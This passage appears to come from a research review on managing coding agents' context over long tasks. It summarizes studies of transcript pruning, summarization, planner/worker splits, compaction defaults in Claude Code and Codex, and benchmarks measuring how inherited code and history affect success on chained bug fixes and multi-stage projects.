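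The team ran four models with and without CORVUS on 573 tasks from two benchmarks. The ranges in the table cover the separate results for each benchmark, and the success rates combine both benchmarks.

| Model | Success, ordinary | Success, CORVUS | Fewer steps | Fewer input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.2% | 20.1% | 5–18% | 9–31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% | 24.6% | 14–30% | 18–45% |
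| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.1% | 29.5% | 28–37% | 43–50% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 20.1% | 21.1% | 5–15% | 15–28% |

Removing outdated file contents from the transcript changed success rates by little more than a point, but agents needed fewer steps. This suggests that outdated contents are not a common cause of failed patches. Agents seem to notice most stale copies eventually, for example when an edit fails because the text to replace no longer exists, and then spend extra steps recovering.

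The reported cost savings are probably too high for a harness that uses prompt caching. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one benchmark, the cost per task fell from $5.27 to $2.62, but both figures correspond to full price for every input token. With caching, an ordinary agent pays much less for the text it resends, but CORVUS puts its block of files after the growing history, so the block moves at every step and the provider has to process it again. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this limits caching, but their dollar figures don't reflect it.

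They also tried ordinary summaries with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 382 of the tasks. Summaries cut input tokens by 29% and left the success rate at about 40%, but the average run grew from 41.5 steps to 53.5. This is further evidence that agents work longer after their history is summarized.

### Separating the planner from the worker

*CodeDelegator* (Fei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that a cleaner transcript improves decisions. In its system, a planner divides the task into parts but never writes or runs code. For each part, the planner starts a new worker, which receives only a specification of the goal, the inputs and the expected outputs. The worker writes code, runs it and fixes errors for up to 20 rounds.

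The worker then reports whether it succeeded, with a short summary, references to any results and, if it failed, a brief diagnosis. The harness discards the rest of the worker's transcript. The planner can accept the result, start another worker with a better specification or change the plan. Results such as tables of data remain in memory as Python objects, so the next worker gets the data itself rather than a description of it.

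On MCPMark, a set of 127 tasks that involve services such as GitHub and Notion, the system succeeded 38.4% of the time with DeepSeek V3.2. A single agent that also acted by writing code succeeded 26.4% of the time. Merging the planner and the worker into one agent lowered the system's success rate by 10.5 points, and replacing the structured messages and separate workspaces with plain-language messages lowered it by 4.7 points. On simulated customer service for an airline, the system scored 63.5%, compared with 59.0% for the single agent.

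A cleaner transcript may not be the only reason for these gains. The planner could make up to 100 assignments of 20 rounds each, while the single agents had a limit of 200 steps. A new worker also starts afresh on a part that failed, which can help even if the old transcript did no harm. None of the tasks was a bug fix in a large repository, where the parts depend on one another more closely and a worker may need to know why an earlier edit was made that way.

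A subagent that explores code has to report enough for the main agent to act on. In Aktas's experiment, many of the failures with a `grep` subagent happened at this hand-off. A report that names the files and line numbers is safer than a description alone, because the main agent can then open the code and check it.

### When summarizing fails

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that lost most of its history. They were training a model by reinforcement learning on terminal tasks that could take more than 300 tool calls. In one training campaign, the summary length they requested did not fit the context budget, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The harness instead kept a short fragment of the history.

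The agents then repeated work they had already finished. The average run grew from 22 turns to 30, and more runs hit their time limit. The campaign kept producing runs and rewards, so no crash alerted the researchers. The longer runs could also have looked like extra useful work or an attempt to collect more reward.

This was a configuration error, so the 98.3% doesn't measure how often summaries fail in a working harness, but it does show what an agent does when its history disappears. Yang and colleagues recommend checking what the agent still knows after each shortening before changing anything else, because a penalty for long runs would not have restored the missing history.

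### What Claude Code and Codex do by default

Claude Code automatically summarizes the conversation when it nears the context window limit. According to Anthropic's documentation, it then re-reads up to five files that it had read or edited in the session, choosing the most recently modified. This gives the agent current code as well as the summary, but it favours files the agent has changed, so a file it read only to understand the bug may be left out.

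If one of the five files is longer than 5,000 tokens, Claude Code restores only its path. At ten tokens per line, 5,000 tokens is about 500 lines of code, roughly the median length of a relevant file in *Agent Retrieval Bench*. Claude Code would therefore restore only the paths of many important files, and the agent would have to open them again.

After summarizing the transcript, Claude Code automatically reloads most of the instructions it loaded at startup, but not rules that apply only to certain folders or file types. Those rules load when Claude Code opens a matching file, so they are summarized with the rest of the transcript. Anthropic advises users to put any rule that must stay in effect in the main instruction file. Users can also tell Claude Code what the summary should focus on, make it summarize earlier, or send large searches to a subagent, which returns only a summary and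 a little metadata.

Decode Claude's *Inside Claude Code's Compaction System*, an outsider's analysis of the program's code, reports that Claude Code drops bulky tool outputs early and writes a summary only when the context window is nearly full. Fan and colleagues' combined strategy uses the same order. The analysis may not match the current version of Claude Code.

OpenAI's *Compaction* guide describes a setting for developers who build their own agents. The setting shortens the conversation on OpenAI's servers once it passes a chosen number of tokens, 200,000 in the guide's example. UK AISI's *Compaction*, a guide to the institute's testing software, explains that the provider compresses the conversation into its own format, which could make it hard for a developer to check what the agent has lost.

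Codex also shortens its transcript automatically. *Mastering Context Compaction in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026), a personal blog post, reports that users can set the threshold that triggers this and that each model otherwise has a default, which OpenAI does not publish. Users can also replace the prompt that asks for the summary and limit how many tokens of each tool output Codex keeps.

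## Whether long work is harder than many short pieces of work

Agents fail long jobs more often than short ones, but that alone doesn't show that the work gets harder as it goes on. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent with four repairs to make, which succeeds at each one 80% of the time when it attempts them separately. Even if the repairs stay equally hard, the agent should complete all four only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time because it has four chances to fail, an effect called error compounding. Only a success rate below 41% would suggest that the earlier repairs made the later ones harder, for example by leaving faults in the files or misleading text in the transcript.

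### Comparing a long job with its parts

To test for this, Peng and colleagues propose dividing a job into stages that tests can check. Researchers start the agent at each stage from a state in which the earlier stages are complete, and measure its success rate q. The expected success rate for the whole job is the product

expected = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

They then let the agent do the whole job without interruption and calculate the horizon residual:

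residual = ln(expected / observed)

A positive residual means the agent did worse on the whole job than expected from its results on the separate parts, and a negative one means it did better. If the expected success rate is 41% but the agent completes all four repairs only 10% of the time, about a quarter as often, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10) ≈ 1.41. With 100 attempts at each repair and 100 at the whole job, Peng and colleagues' error formula gives a standard error of about 0.32. Most of that uncertainty comes from the whole job, which the agent completed only ten times.

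Multiplying average success rates assumes that the stages are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose each job needs four repairs, and the agent succeeds at every repair in the easy half of its jobs and at 60% of repairs in the hard half. Its average is 80% per repair, which predicts that it will complete 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of jobs, but it completes (1 + 0.6⁴)/2 ≈ 56%. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend multiplying the rates within each job before averaging over jobs. Multiplying also assumes that the agent never recovers from a failed stage. An agent that notices at the fourth repair that the second was wrong, and goes back to fix it, can complete more jobs than this calculation predicts.

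A residual of 1.41 could come from damaged code, a distracting transcript, a forgotten goal or a smaller budget per repair than in the separate runs. Splitting the residual by stage shows which stages had less success than expected, but a fault from the first repair may not cause a failure until the third. To find the cause, researchers have to change one part of the history, such as the files or the transcript, and keep the rest the same.

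### ChainSWE: inheriting code from earlier fixes

Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) did this in *ChainSWE* with 304 issues from 54 Python projects, arranged in 100 chains. Of these chains, 97 have three bugs, and the fixes within a chain overlap in the files, functions or classes they change. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, worked through the chains under three conditions. The table averages their results over three ways of managing the transcript, and its columns for single bugs cover only the 97 chains of three.

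| Code from earlier fixes | Conversation | First bug | Second bug | Third bug | All bugs | Whole chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' | Fresh | 55.4% | 62.8% | 64.9% | 58.9% | 20.0% |
| Agent's own | Fresh | 55.8% | 34.9% | 21.9% | 36.5% | 17.0% |
| Agent's own | Kept | 55.4% | 35.3% | 23.2% | 36.9% | 16.7% |

Agents that started from the developers' code fixed the later bugs slightly more often than the first bug, so the later bugs are no harder in themselves. When agents started from their own earlier code instead, success per bug fell from 58.9% to 36.5%. The kind of error compounding seen with four repairs can't explain this drop, because the figure is an average per bug and doesn't require the agent to fix them all.

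Keeping the conversation made almost no difference on average. The exception was GPT-5.5, whose success per bug rose from 42.2% to 46.8% when it kept the conversation, so the old transcript seems to have helped this model more than it hurt. For the other models, the transcript may have had no effect, or its benefits and harms may have cancelled out.

Success on whole chains fell much less, from 20.0% to 17.0%. The 20.0% is the share of chains in which the agent fixed every bug when it started each fix from correct code. This figure can serve as the expected rate because it combines results within each chain, as Peng and colleagues recommend. The residual is then only ln(20.0/17.0) ≈ 0.16.

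The small residual is compatible with the large drop per bug. An agent completes a chain only if it fixes every bug in it, so the residual reflects only later bugs that started from working code. A chain was hardly more difficult than its parts until a fix failed, after which the agent rarely fixed the bugs that followed. The averages imply that by the third bug, at least 65% of chains contained a failed fix, and that the agent fixed the third bug in at most about 10% of those chains. When given the developers' code instead, it fixed the third bug in at least 46% of the same chains.

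The scoring may account for some of this. A bug counts as fixed only if the tests that passed before the developers' fix still pass, and these can include the tests for a bug earlier in the chain. If the agent didn't fix that earlier bug, its failing tests could cause the next fix to be scored as a failure even if that fix is correct.

Jin and colleagues attribute 48% of the later failures in their basic set-up to the chain, because the same agent fixed the same bug when it started from correct code. Some of those failures may be due to chance, since an agent that fixes a bug half the time will often fail in one run and succeed in another. Where they could trace a failure to one shared file, the earlier patch had left something out about nine times as often as it had changed too much. In a chain from the medical imaging library MONAI, the developers' fix changed five files, but the agent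 edited only the two named in the issue, which caused a later test to fail. The agent might have found the other three by investigating more widely, but nothing in the issue indicated that they needed to change.

### When inherited code fails its tests

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, built 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python repositories. Five coding systems, each run separately with GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, attempted every task after the first twice, once on top of the developers' earlier patches and once on top of their own. Every task began in a fresh session, so the two attempts differed only in the files they started from. The researchers scored each new task by its own tests, and again by those tests plus the tests of all earlier tasks.

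The table shows how much success changed when the agent built on its own code.

| Agent's own starting code | Pairs of runs | New task alone | New task and all earlier tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | −5.6 points | −14.0 points |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 points | −21.9 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | +2.3 points |

The loss of 5.6 points on the new task is much smaller than the 22 points in *ChainSWE*, which suggests that scoring accounts for part of the larger loss, although the systems and tasks also differ. The loss on the new task is unlikely to be due to chance, because it appeared in all ten combinations of system and model. On the first task, where both runs started from the same code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction.

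Pan and colleagues conclude that agent-written code is as good a starting point as the developers' code if it passes the earlier tests. The data support this for the combined score, where the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.9 to +5.5 points. The support is weaker for the score on the new task alone, where the interval runs from −4.0 to +1.1 points, so a larger drop is possible.

Two thirds of the later tasks started from code that already failed an earlier test, and the agent ended with all the tests passing in only 1.9% of those cases. This is weak evidence about whether agents can repair such faults, because they couldn't see the tests and hadn't been told that anything was broken. Agents often recover from errors within a single run, where they can see an error message.

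An agent can repeat a mistake by reading code it wrote for an earlier task. In one repository, the agent first had to add a function that reads a patch from a string. Its code dropped the line endings when it split the string into lines, and the hidden tests failed. The next task was to make a related constructor accept strings. In a fresh session, without the earlier transcript, the agent read its earlier code and reused the same method, so it failed the second task too. When it started instead from the developers' code, which treats the string like an open file, it solved the second task.

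Inherited code can also help. Among the cases that passed all earlier tests, agents used about 14% fewer tokens when their previous change had touched more of the functions the next task needed. Pan and colleagues examined several such properties after the runs, so this finding needs further testing.

### SWE-Milestone: continuous work on one project

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied longer jobs by grouping the changes between releases of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, which average 570 lines of code each. In separate runs, the agent began each milestone with the developers' code and no history. In continuous runs, it worked through all of a project's milestones in order, keeping its own code and one long conversation that the harness shortened when necessary.

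Strong models scored roughly 80% or higher on separate milestones, but the best score in continuous work was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenHands. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on separate milestones and 21.1% in continuous work.

The files and the transcript both changed, so these scores can't show which caused the fall. Other measurements suggest that the files caused it. The agents kept adding new features at a nearly steady rate, while tests of existing behaviour broke and often stayed broken. Deng and colleagues traced broken tests in the runs of Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and found that failures inherited from earlier milestones made up a growing share of the problems in later ones.

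The scoring makes the fall look larger. A milestone's score combines the share of target tests that the agent gets to pass with a measure of safety, which is

fixed tests / (fixed tests + broken tests)

apart from a small correction. An average scikit-learn milestone has 97 target tests and more than 22,000 tests that should keep passing. If an agent passes all 97 but 500 of the others fail, which is about 2%, it scores only about 28%. A fault that remains in the code probably lowers the score of every later milestone as well. The high separate scores are also partly built in, because annotators revised the task descriptions until strong models scored 80–90% on separate runs.

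The one clear advantage of continuous work was that, after an initial period of exploration, agents needed fewer turns per milestone than in separate runs (a median of about 0.83 times as many), apparently because they already knew the repository. Towards the end, they needed more turns than in separate runs as they tried to deal with accumulated errors. In a continuous run that Deng and colleagues plotted minute by minute, the agent searched and read more at the start of each milestone and after each major summary of its history.

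### Resets and summaries in long runs

A long transcript might still slow an agent down after many hours. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports that agents left to run for tens of hours became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops, even with automatic summaries. The researchers found that it helped to restart the session every hour and have the agent save notes to files five minutes beforehand, but they did not test this in a controlled comparison. The set-up may also have contributed. Whenever an agent ended its turn, it received the same message telling it to continue with whatever it wanted to do, so the transcript filled with identical messages, unlike in ordinary coding work.

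Peng and colleagues discuss another possible sign of trouble in results from the benchmark SWE-Marathon. None of the 71 runs in which the agent summarized its history succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the other runs. If summaries made no difference and the runs were otherwise alike, about six of the 71 should have succeeded. But the two groups probably differed, because a struggling agent produces more text and so is more likely to need a summary.

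*LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested the effect of resetting an agent's working state during long data analyses, where variables and intermediate results stay in memory between steps. Clearing them slightly helped runs that had been doing badly and substantially hurt runs that had been doing well. The paper attributes this to the reset removing accumulated errors from weak runs and useful work from strong ones. Chance could also explain part of the pattern, because unusually bad or good runs tend to be followed by more average ones on a second try.

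### Long jobs in stages

Doing a job in stages can work better than doing it all at once. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the same 61 development tasks in Claude Code. The agent received all the requirements at the start, received them in stages, or received them in stages along with reports of anything that failed. In both staged versions, it kept its files and conversation between stages.

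| Model | All at once | In stages | In stages, with failure reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 54.1% | 70.5% |
| Average of all 12 | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% |

If accumulated history were the main obstacle, working in stages should not have helped this much. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of history, because an agent that works in stages also gets several turns at the code instead of one. Each new request also leaves out anything that already works, so the agent can tell what is still missing.

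Most finished work also kept working. When Feng and colleagues rechecked requirements that had already passed, 11.4% had since broken. But when a stage failed its checks, the agent got everything working within two rounds of failure reports only 15.4% of the time. Sometimes it fixed the reported problem while another requirement still failed.

Agents have also kept large packages mostly working through many releases. In *SWE-Chain* (2026), agents upgraded nine Python packages through 12 sequences of releases, with about 13 upgrades in each. They carried their own code from one release to the next but started a new session for each release. A sequence took roughly two to five hours. At the end, the code passed 92.2% of the tests with GPT-5.5 in Codex and 91.9% with Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code.

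Many of those tests check behaviour that the packages had from the start, so the pass rates mainly show that the agents did limited damage. On the tests for new behaviour, GPT-5.5 passed 57.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 60.8%. The agents never attempted the same upgrades from the developers' code, so it isn't clear how many of the missing features were due to inherited faults rather than the difficulty of the upgrades.
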